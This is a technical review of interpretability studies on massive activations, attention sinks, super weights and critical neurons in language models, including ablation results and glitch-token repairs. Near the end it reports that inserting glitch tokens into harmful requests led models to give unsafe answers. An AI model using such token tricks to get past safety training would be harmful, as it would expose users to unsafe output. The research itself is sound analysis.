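| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
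|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (based on Llama) | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds only in Llama 2 7B. The DeepSeek model comes close, but SiLU clearly changes most of the signal in the two Qwen-based models, so the formula can't describe the whole block there. However, the test covers thousands of intermediate values, most of which may contribute nothing to the spike. Squared growth only requires SiLU to leave nearly unchanged the few gate values that feed the spiking channels.

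The analysis by Mao and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose that one input channel c has a large positive value x_c while the other channels stay fixed. As x_c grows, SiLU keeps only the positive gate values, and the block's output approaches

y ≈ x_c² · Σ_i W_gate[i,c] · W_up[i,c] · w_i,

where w_i is column i of the down-projection, and the sum includes only those i for which W_gate[i,c] is positive. If x_c is large and negative, the columns with negative gate weights take their place. The output still grows with the square of the input, even though SiLU removes many of the intermediate values.

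In Llama 3.2 1B, the decisive input is channel 894 in the second layer. For a random sequence beginning with the Czech word "stejně", this channel had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. On the next four tokens, channel 894 stayed between −0.8 and 1.0. Column 1417 of the down-projection accounts for 99.98% of the sum for this channel, measuring each column's contribution by its squared length. That column contains a few very large entries, so the block's output has the pattern of a massive activation, with values of around 400.

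Mao and colleagues also fed the block random inputs with occasional extreme values. Moving the largest value into channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into channel 0 or 1742 did not. A large value in channel 894 is therefore enough to trigger the amplifier, even when the rest of the input is random.

A second experiment suggests that the first token does not need an unusual value in channel 894 to produce the attention sink. The researchers ran the model on ten ordinary sentences and changed only that value. With the original value, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. The share stayed near 89% until the value fell below about −2.5, and it dropped to 46% at −7.5 and lower, so an ordinary value such as 0 or 1 would have left the sink in place. Either the first token's other channels still triggered the spike, or a much smaller spike was enough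 to produce the sink. Mao and colleagues describe channel 894 as controlling the massive activations, but this result fits better with a trigger direction that depends heavily on channel 894 and also on other channels.

The other five models also have a gating channel, at a different position in each. In the two Qwen-based models and Ministral, this channel has to be strongly negative rather than positive. Llama 3.2 1B relies on a single down-projection column, while the others use two or three columns of similar shape.

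### What the gains add

The gating channel's value of 8.8 is measured after normalization, so it includes the effect of the learned gains. Shi and colleagues studied this effect in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activation appears in the seventh layer. The normalized vector that enters this layer's feed-forward block is much longer for the first token than for other tokens, whereas in earlier layers the lengths are similar. RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length before applying the gains, so the difference must come from the gains, which are large in the channels where the first token has large values.

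To separate the two causes, Shi and colleagues removed each component of the seventh layer in turn. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still had raised values in the middle of the network, but they faded in deeper layers. Without the normalization before that block, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. They conclude that the feed-forward block creates the massive activation and the normalization determines its scale. But removing the normalization removes both the gains and the division by the vector's length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the gains alone.

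Sun, Canziani and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues all trace massive activations to an early feed-forward block that responds far more strongly to the first token than to others. The first two groups also agree that the block's output grows with the square of its input and that a few down-projection columns determine the output's shape. Both accounts are compatible with the role of the gains, because multiplying a gain into the next matrices changes the trigger direction and the eigenvalues in their formulas. The groups disagree about how SiLU behaves and whether one channel is enough to describe the trigger, and no single description of these points fits all the models tested.

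Studies also differ on where the spike occurs. Shi and colleagues place it in the sixth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, while Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of the DeepSeek model, which is based on a Llama model of the same size. The two groups used different criteria to choose the layer, which could explain the difference. For Qwen3 8B, Shi and colleagues agree with Sun, Canziani and colleagues on the seventh layer.

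### How the residual stream carries the spike

The spike remains after the early block writes it because each later block only adds to the residual stream. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, the middle blocks' additions to the spiking channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, or about 2 to 20 for a spike of 2,000. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations stay nearly constant from the second layer to the thirtieth of 32.

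An experiment in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this explanation. Without residual connections, massive activations still emerged in early layers, but they largely stopped spreading through the network.

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values about as large as the massive activations but opposite in sign, which returns the channels to a normal range. In Llama 2 7B, block 62 of 64 does this. Llama 2 13B uses blocks 78 and 79 of 80, and Qwen2.5 14B spreads the cancellation over four of its last seven blocks. The feed-forward blocks that take part have the same kind of large quadratic terms as the early amplifier.

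Shi and colleagues found that massive activations appear again in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but they leave this unexplained. In the related Qwen3-8B, the cancelling blocks are in the last two layers too, so the large values could be part of the cancellation.

### What normalization does to a spike

Later blocks never receive the spike at full size, because they normalize the residual stream first. Consider a vector with 4,096 channels, where one channel is 2,000 and all the others are 1. RMSNorm, before the gains, divides each value by

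√((2,000² + 4,095 · 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 31.3.

Normalization reduces the spike to 64 and every other channel from 1 to 0.03. If the spike in the residual stream were set to zero, the divisor would be almost exactly 1, so the other 4,095 channels would keep their value of 1 and enter the next block about 31 times larger.

The spike's exact size matters much less. Doubling it to 4,000 leaves its normalized value at 64, because no channel's normalized value can exceed the square root of the number of channels. The other channels shrink from 0.03 to 0.016, but they were already negligible.

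When a vector has two spikes, its normalized form depends mainly on their ratio. In Llama 2 7B, normalization turns the average spike values of 2,557 and −1,507 into about 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. The ratio is nearly the same for every token that has massive activations, so their normalized vectors are nearly identical. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that these tokens' vectors pointed in varying directions before the amplifying block and in almost the same direction after it.

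The gains then reduce the spikes. Li and colleagues measured the first token's vector as it entered the third layer of Llama 2 7B, with the gains included. Channel 2533 had a size of 1.26, so its gain can only be a few hundredths. The channel was still 263 times as large as the average of 0.0048.

### From a constant vector to an attention sink

When an attention head computes the first token's key and value vectors, only the spiking channels contribute much. Both vectors are therefore almost the same in every text, whatever the token means.

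A constant key becomes a sink if the queries of other tokens match it well. Suppose a token compares its query with 100 keys. If 99 of them score −5 and the first token's key scores 1, the softmax gives the first token 80% of the attention. If all 100 scored −5, it would get 1%. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in real models, after the massive activations appear, the scores between ordinary tokens are often negative, while the tokens with massive activations receive slightly positive scores.

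The head's query matrix determines whether this happens. Li and colleagues compared the first token's key with the main direction of each head's query matrix in the third layer of Llama 2 7B. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly all tokens gave the first token a positive score. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in other heads, ordinary keys fit the queries about as well as the sink's key or better, and attention depends on the content of the text.

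The sink's value vector is also nearly constant, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds almost the same vector to every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare this vector to a bias. It gives the head a stable default output when no earlier token is relevant. Setting the massive activations to their average values left Llama 2 7B's performance unchanged, as expected if they work as constants.

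This dependence explains how one weight can affect a whole text. In Llama 2 7B, 29 attention blocks of 32 heads each lie between the block that creates the spike and the one that cancels it. All 928 heads compute the first token's key and value from the spiking channels. Without the spike, the other channels are no longer suppressed, so each head computes a different key and value from them. Later tokens that attended to the sink then receive different inputs throughout the middle of the network.

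Attention sinks can also form without massive activations, as they do in some models trained with other kinds of normalization. Even in Llama 3.2 1B, the first token kept 46% of the attention after the gating channel was pushed far enough to remove the massive activations.

### The same weights in separate studies

The super weights that Yu and colleagues found fit this mechanism closely. According to a list published by Apple, the super weight in Llama 2 7B is in row 2533 and column 7890 of the second layer's down-projection. In Llama 2 13B, it is in row 4743 and column 7678 of the fourth layer's down-projection. These rows write to channels 2533 and 4743. Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in the same channels, starting in the same layers.

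If the rows had been chosen at random, the chance of hitting one of the two known channels in both models would be about one in five million. But researchers find super weights by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down-projection, so they were likely to find the same channels. The match mainly confirms that both groups observed the same spike and that it enters the residual stream through the down-projection.

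The column is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues singled out intermediate value 7890 because its gate and up rows are long, and Mao and colleagues found the same column by calculating which columns dominate when the gating channel is large. Both methods start from the size of stored weights in other matrices. Mao and colleagues also list a second column, 10411, so the super weight may not be the only important contributor in Llama 2 7B.

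Sun, Chen and colleagues note that earlier work found an exceptional normalization weight in channel 2100 of Llama 2 13B, the model's other massive-activation channel, and that removing this weight severely damages the model. Changing either the amplifier or the normalization weights can thus disturb the same signal.

### Why training produces large values

Chance in training largely determines which channels have massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia trained with different random seeds. The three largest channels on the sink token were different in every version. In the version they followed closely, the final top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps and remained so to the end. A list of weight positions that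 are dangerous to change therefore applies only to one set of trained weights and to models derived from it.

One possible explanation for the large values is that they protect the sink token from excessive updates during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there. Normalization divides these gradients by the root mean square of the token's channels, the same divisor it uses in the forward computation. In the example with one channel at 2,000, the divisor of 31.3 would reduce the gradient about 31-fold.

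McClendon and colleagues tested the relationship in a 51-million-parameter model by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the divisor stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the explanation predicts. But removing the largest channel changed the divisor by only about 5%, so the test covered a narrow range. This small change also indicates that several large channels contribute to the divisor in this model. In fully trained Pythia models, a few channels are far larger than the rest, and McClendon and colleagues could not determine why those channels stay large while others of similar size shrink.

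## What happens when critical weights, neurons or activations are removed

If massive activations work as constants, a model should break when they are removed but keep working when they are held at a fixed value. Researchers have tested this on the activations themselves and have also removed the weights and neurons that produce them.

### Zeroing an activation or fixing it at its mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero only at the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers as usual. In Llama 2 7B, this changed at most four values, and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 5.47 to infinity. In Llama 2 13B, which has two massive activations, it rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Mean accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8% in the 7B model and from 71.9% to 37.5% in the 13B model. Guessing would give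 about 40%, because three of the tests have two options and the others have four.

A control experiment zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. But the median activation in Llama 2 7B is only about 0.2, so zeroing it is a tiny change compared with zeroing a massive activation of 2,500. The control therefore can't show whether the damage comes from the special position of the massive activations or from the size of the change.

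A second intervention helps to settle this. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 passages. Perplexity stayed at 5.47, and mean accuracy went from 68.95% to 68.94%. One can write a massive activation as

a = μ + δ,

where μ is its average and δ is its deviation from the average in the current text. Setting a to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only δ. Since removing δ makes no difference, the damage from zeroing must come from the loss of μ.

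The largest activation has a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its average often shifts it by 100 or more, hundreds of times the size of a typical activation. The model still works after such a shift because normalization makes the exact size of a spike nearly irrelevant. The variation in these values therefore carries no information necessary for the model to work. The experiment tested only two settings, so it does not show that the exact average matters.

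### The same test in other models

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions in 17 models with massive activations. They placed a special start-of-text token before each passage, as most of these models expect. Zeroing the massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. The results for the other 14 models on WikiText varied enormously:

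| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo 7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
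| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Setting massive activations to their averages never changed perplexity on WikiText by more than 0.02, so the results of both studies support the conclusion that these activations behave as constants. The results differ on whether models always need these constants, because eight of the 17 models did almost as well without them.

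Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse when their massive activations were removed. Collapse was more common in models where these activations appear abruptly in the early layers, stay constant through the middle and disappear abruptly at the end. In Falcon 2 11B, they grow in several steps across the middle layers, and removing them had little effect. Gemma 7B is an exception because it collapsed even though its activations spike in the last layer.

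In some cases, the intervention may have been harmless because it zeroes the massive activations only where they first appear. In Phi-2 and OPT, the large values accumulate over many layers, so later blocks can rebuild much of what was removed. Testing whether these models need massive activations at all would require suppressing them in every layer.

Without the start-of-text token, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have no massive activations to remove. But every Gemma model in the study predicts text less well without the token.

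### Deleting a single weight

Yu and colleagues found the weights responsible by looking for spikes in the input and output of the down-projection. If one input value and one weight are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates an output channel. The position of the output spike then gives the weight's row, and the position of the input spike gives its column. Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt, deleted the weight they found and repeated the procedure until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most models had one to three such weights, and Phi-3-mini had six. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B had them in the same positions as the original models.

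In Llama-7B, deleting the one super weight lowered mean accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. As a control, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. Accuracy fell only to 69.2%, and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the damage when they describe the remaining accuracy as no better than guessing. The altered model still scored 39.6% on ARC-Easy and 39.4% on SciQ, two science tests where guessing gives 25%. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, which requires a model to produce the last word of a passage instead of choosing from a list.

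Deleting the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. To test whether this reduction explains all the damage, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation to its original value at the layer where it first appears. Mean accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering 42% of the loss. This estimate is doubtful because the reported scores on two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the original scores to two decimal places after restoration, while scores on the other five remain far below their original values. Such a match is unlikely and may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. Restoring the activation lowered perplexity only from 1,211 to 721.

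Losing the massive activation ruins Llama 2 7B, but restoring it is not enough to repair Llama-7B after its super weight is removed. This may be partly because the super weight contributes to its channel for every token, and restoring a single activation leaves out the other contributions. If Llama-7B also has massive activations at full stops or line breaks, as Llama 2 7B does, those would still be missing.

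Enlarging the super weight is much safer than deleting it. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3, and in each model they plotted, some factor above 1 slightly improved mean accuracy. In Llama-7B, for example, the WinoGrande score rose from 70.0% to 71.1%. Gains this small could come from choosing the best of several factors, but the absence of harm is consistent with how normalization works.

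### Why common words take over

Without the super weight, Llama-7B assigns much more probability to stopwords (very common words and punctuation marks). Across 500 passages from LAMBADA, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

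Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses stopwords, but the measurements also fit the explanation that the model loses access to the context when the weight is removed. A model that predicts only from how often each token occurs will always favour tokens such as "the" and the comma. Without a stable attention sink, many heads pass on different vectors from usual, so the evidence for "cold" may never reach the output in usable form. In that case, stopwords gain probability because more specific predictions lose it, and the super weight has no special connection with stopwords.

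### Replication and the failure of magnitude

Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights in five models, and performance, measured by perplexity, collapsed in all of them. Accuracy in the table is on ARC-Easy, a four-choice test.

| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
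| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

They instead deleted the two largest weights in five other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B. This changed perplexity by less than 0.2% and accuracy on two tests by less than half a point.

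A weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance because its contribution also depends on its input, the observation that motivated Wanda. The largest weight in Qwen2.5 1.5B is 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but only the OLMo model collapsed. Yu and colleagues' results from deleting 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B support the same conclusion.

Choosing weights by magnitude may still find the right ones in some models. Subramanian and colleagues say in their description of the method that they chose the two weights in each OLMo model by magnitude, but in their results table they credit the list published by Yu and colleagues. The two methods could select the same weights in those models.

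The other five models may still have super weights despite the harmless deletions, because Subramanian and colleagues did not look for activation spikes in them. Two of the five, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations. Some weights in these two models must therefore produce activations that the models depend on, although removing those activations might require deleting several weights. Gemma 2 9B is more likely to lack super weights, since zeroing its massive activations raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09.

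Activation spikes can also be misleading. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the spike method to several mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many feed-forward networks, called experts. Every model had candidate super weights, but only a Qwen3 model lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel deleted them. Some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but not in an average over 100 varied prompts. Confirming that a candidate is a super weight therefore requires deleting it.

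The three critical weights in the Qwen3 model lie in three experts already known to be important. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) had found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that removing these three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel's result suggests that most of the weights in those experts are not needed to explain the failure. The altered model still scored above chance on MMLU, because the test compared only the probabilities of four answer letters.

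### Five rows against all the others

Deleting a super weight stops one intermediate value from reaching one channel. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, removed whole intermediate values instead. They gave the model its start-of-text token and found the five largest intermediate values in the early block that creates the massive activations. They then set the rows of W_gate and W_up that compute these values to zero. In Llama 3 8B, this changes

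2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights,

or 0.0005% of the model. In a second experiment, they kept these rows and zeroed all the others in the same two matrices. Each matrix has 14,336 rows, so this changes

2 × 14,331 × 4,096 ≈ 117.4 million weights,

which is about 2,866 times as many.

The table gives average perplexity on three collections of text and mean accuracy on the five tests that Sun, Chen and colleagues used. The 405-billion-parameter model ran with 8-bit weights.

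| Model | Original | Five rows of each matrix zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.22 (73.0%) | 122.74 (39.4%) | 20.95 (71.0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.43 (80.1%) | 7,707 (38.9%) | 6.89 (59.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.61 (81.3%) | 1,135 (38.1%) | 5.81 (76.4%) |

In all three models, deleting the critical rows did far more damage than deleting all the other rows at once, even though the critical group was smaller. This comparison makes a control with randomly chosen rows unnecessary.

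Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the block has one indispensable function, creating the massive activation, and that the model can partly do without the rest of its output, which is one contribution among many. Oh and colleagues also infer that pre-training concentrates learning on these few rows, but the results don't establish this, because most of what a model has learned could still be in other blocks, which the experiment left intact.

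In Llama 3 70B, keeping only five rows raised perplexity slightly but lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 85.8% to 45.9%. Oh and colleagues found that models with at least 70 billion parameters need about 30 rows to maintain their performance, whereas a single row is nearly enough for Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The count of 40,960 weights also depends partly on which matrices are edited. If a row of W_gate is zero, the gate value is zero, and SiLU maps zero to zero. The product with the up value is then zero whether or not the corresponding row of W_up is deleted. Deleting only the five rows of W_gate, or only the five matching columns of the down-projection, would change 20,480 weights and produce exactly the same outputs.

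Model families differ in how sensitive they are to zeroed weights. When Oh and colleagues zeroed rows in each matrix, Llama models of every size lost accuracy noticeably after three rows, and Mistral 7B did after five. In the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, they zeroed rows only in the expert that handles the start-of-text token. Zeroing 50 rows there reduced accuracy considerably but did not break the model completely. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium was more robust than the smaller Phi-3-mini.

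Gemma 2 models lost almost no accuracy even when Oh and colleagues zeroed both matrices. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Gemma 2 2B, its perplexity rose from 8 to 102. These results seem to conflict, but the interventions differ. The other blocks can still produce large values after one early block is disabled, whereas Owen and colleagues removed the values directly. Oh and colleagues also compared the model families by accuracy, which can stay high even when perplexity rises considerably.

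### Masking whole neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Yu and colleagues searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for small groups of neurons that a model cannot do without. A neuron here is one output of a matrix. Most of the critical neurons they found are outputs of the down-projection, where each neuron corresponds to one channel of the block's output. Masking one of these neurons in Llama 3 8B has the same effect as deleting a row of 14,336 weights. A super weight lies where such a row crosses one of the columns that Oh and colleagues made ineffective, so either intervention can remove it along with thousands of less important weights.

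Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, which does not fit their definition of a neuron. Each row of the model's main matrices has at least 8,192 weights, so 72 billion parameters can form at most about nine million rows. The 1.1 billion figure may count the same output separately at different tokens. The number of neurons masked is therefore more informative than the tiny fractions the paper reports.

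To find critical neurons, Qin and colleagues first added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text 100 times and ranked all neurons by how much their outputs changed. They then masked the first neuron in the ranking, the first two, the first three and so on, until perplexity on the same text was at least ten times the original. This search is greedy because it never unmasks a neuron.

The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, and five or fewer were enough in 12 of the 21 models. Masking three neurons raised perplexity on WikiText from 10.2 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and from 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma 7B. Masking 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B raised it from 7.4 to 101, which meets the tenfold criterion but is a much smaller increase. As a control, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only gradually.

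The same neurons came first for any text longer than ten tokens, in five languages. They also remained critical after further training.

In most models, perplexity stayed near its original value as more neurons were masked, then suddenly rose sharply. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama was asked for the capital of France. "Paris" was still its top prediction after one neuron was masked, with a probability of 74%, and after two, with 46%. After three, the probability was 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 tokens ranked higher.

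For two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues measured perplexity after masking every possible combination:

| Neurons masked | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Qin and colleagues interpret this as a circuit of cooperating neurons that can compensate for one another. A simpler explanation is normalization. If each of the four neurons writes a large value to a different channel of the first token, the divisor stays large as long as one of these values remains, and the token's normalized vector stays nearly constant. The ordinary channels return to full size only when the last large value is removed. The experiment does not test this explanation, since it does not compare the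 critical neurons with the channels that carry massive activations.

Qin and colleagues argue that the neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the results were almost the same with 16-, 32- and 64-bit numbers. But that comparison only rules out rounding errors, since a massive activation is large in any number format.

The combinations show that none of the four neurons can be left out of the group in these two models, although a different group of three might also cause collapse. In the other models, the search may have included neurons that don't contribute to the collapse, because it had to mask every neuron ranked above a critical one. The counts of 45 for Qwen2.5-32B and 28 for a DeepSeek model of the same size are therefore upper limits on the number needed. A large count can mean that a model is robust or that the ranking is poor at identifying its critical neurons.

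The ranking by sensitivity to noise may also explain why Qin and colleagues' results conflict with those of Oh and colleagues. When Qin and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked neurons in the gate and up matrices, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3B version. They conclude that catastrophic failure is confined to the down-projection. But Oh and colleagues ruined much larger Llama models by deleting five rows in each of those two matrices, chosen by the size of the intermediate values they produce. So the gate and up matrices do contain critical rows, which a ranking by sensitivity to noise can miss.

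Masking the critical neurons reduced the scores of three models of about 70 billion parameters to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including some multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score above zero. The MMLU-Pro evaluation accepted only answers given in one exact wording within 50 tokens, so a model that writes gibberish scores zero regardless of which option it would have chosen. The zeros show that the models could no longer write usable answers, which is a different failure from losing the knowledge that the tests measure.

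### Models that also process images

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for critical neurons in two models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking four outputs of the down-projection raised perplexity from 2–3.3 to more than 10,000 for all ten kinds of object they tested. Masking the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. Masking neurons in the visual parts did much less damage. Even with 17 to 30% of the image encoder's neurons masked, the model still wrote fluently, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures.

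The four critical neurons are in the layers where massive activations are created and cancelled. LLaVA-1.5-7B contains a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, which creates massive activations in two channels in its second layer and cancels them in its thirty-first. Lu and colleagues found two of the neurons in each of these layers. They do not identify the channels, so the match only suggests a link.

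The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after Lu and colleagues had masked between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object in the image. They conclude that it is more robust, but they ranked its neurons by a different formula and masked them in steps of 100. They also acknowledge that their method does not guarantee finding the smallest possible set. InstructBLIP's language model descends from the original Llama-7B, in which deleting one weight causes collapse. Fine-tuning left the super weights in place in the two models that Yu and colleagues checked, so InstructBLIP may well have the same weak point, but Lu and colleagues did not test that weight on its own.

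## Changes to the embedding and output layers

Each row of the embedding and unembedding matrices belongs to one token, whereas the critical weights inside the blocks are used for every text. The model reads an embedding row only when its token occurs in the text, so a faulty row usually harms only texts that contain that token. A faulty unembedding row can affect every prediction, because the model uses all the unembedding rows each time it makes one.

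### The reach of an input row

A change to a token's input embedding row affects the positions where the token occurs and can spread to later ones through attention. The breadth of the damage therefore depends largely on how common the token is. A token with a frequency of one in a million occurs in about one in 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, while a comma occurs in nearly all of them.

The start-of-text token is the main exception, because in many models it begins every input and carries the massive activations. A change to its embedding row could therefore disrupt the model's processing of any text. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments removed the activations without changing the row. Some changes to the row would probably be harmless, because almost any token in first position produces massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

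The largest test of input-row edits comes from attempts to repair glitch tokens, vocabulary entries on which a model behaves erratically. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposed GlitchEdit, which changes the embedding rows of such tokens without training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied GlitchEdit to ten models, mixing each glitch token's row with the rows of one to ten similar tokens that worked normally. A token counted as normal if the model could repeat it, spell it and count its characters. The edits repaired 154,382 glitch tokens, and only 182 of about 1.58 million normal tokens stopped working.

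GlitchEdit repaired 13,031 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Each token's row has 4,096 entries, so the repairs changed more than 53 million weights, but only 11 of 106,230 normal tokens failed afterwards. By contrast, deleting three super weights from the closely related Llama 3 8B made its perplexity infinite.

### Rows that training barely touched

Many models contain faulty embedding rows that nobody has edited. Developers usually build the vocabulary with a separate algorithm and separate text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training data. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which has its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and several later models.

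Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for such undertrained tokens in more than 20 models. They used the stored rows to pick the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then tested those tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token highly probable as output. They counted a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. This confirmed 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Typically, 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary was undertrained. The models can handle ordinary text despite these rows, which is further evidence that a bad input row does local damage.

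The two rows of an undertrained token have different histories. If the matrices are separate, the input row receives no gradient until the token appears. It stays near its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure includes weight decay, which steadily reduces weights. The output row changes at every training step, because the gradient for token i's row is

(p_i − y_i) h,

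where h is the final hidden state, p_i is the token's predicted probability, and y_i is 1 if the token is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, every gradient step pushes the row away from h. Land and Bartolo argue that the rows of such tokens therefore come to share a direction that gives them strongly negative logits. The model has learned never to produce these tokens, which protects its other predictions.

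Even within a sentence, a bad input row mostly harms the model's handling of that row's own token. GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and replaces each glitch token in the input with shorter tokens that spell the same text. On tasks that depended on the glitch token, such as copying a sentence that contains it, this raised mean accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% across five models. When Tang and colleagues asked three models about other words in the same sentence, the replacement changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The damage does spread weakly to later text, since the replacement reduced the loss on the next 32 tokens by an average of 3.8% across the ten models.

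These averages may understate the effect of the worst tokens. The three tests label 12 to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, and about a fifth of these cause errors only in counting characters. Local damage can also be serious. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. Replacing the tokens reduced that share to 6.1%.

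### How one output row affects every prediction

If r_i is the output row for token i and h is the final hidden state, the token's logit is z_i = r_i · h, and the softmax gives it the probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Now suppose that someone adds a token with logit z to the vocabulary. The denominator becomes Z + e^z, so the new probability of each old token is

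p_i′ = p_i · Z / (Z + e^z).

Every old probability shrinks by the same factor, and the ratios between old tokens stay the same. The KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones averages log(p_i / p_i′) over the old tokens. This logarithm is the same for all of them, so

KL = log(1 + e^z / Z).

The loss on any old token rises by the same amount. If Z is equal at every position, this multiplies perplexity on a text made of old tokens by 1 + e^z / Z.

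A row of zeros always gives a logit of 0, whatever the hidden state, and e^0 = 1. Its effect depends entirely on the size of Z:

| Z before the addition | Probability of the new token | KL divergence | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^10 ≈ 22,026 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 1.00005 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| e^−20 ≈ 0.000000002 | 99.9999998% | 20 | 485 million |

All three cases could start from the same predictions, because subtracting 30 from every logit reduces Z from e^10 to e^−20 without changing any probability. A model with strongly negative logits can therefore work normally until someone adds a row whose logit isn't shifted by the same amount.

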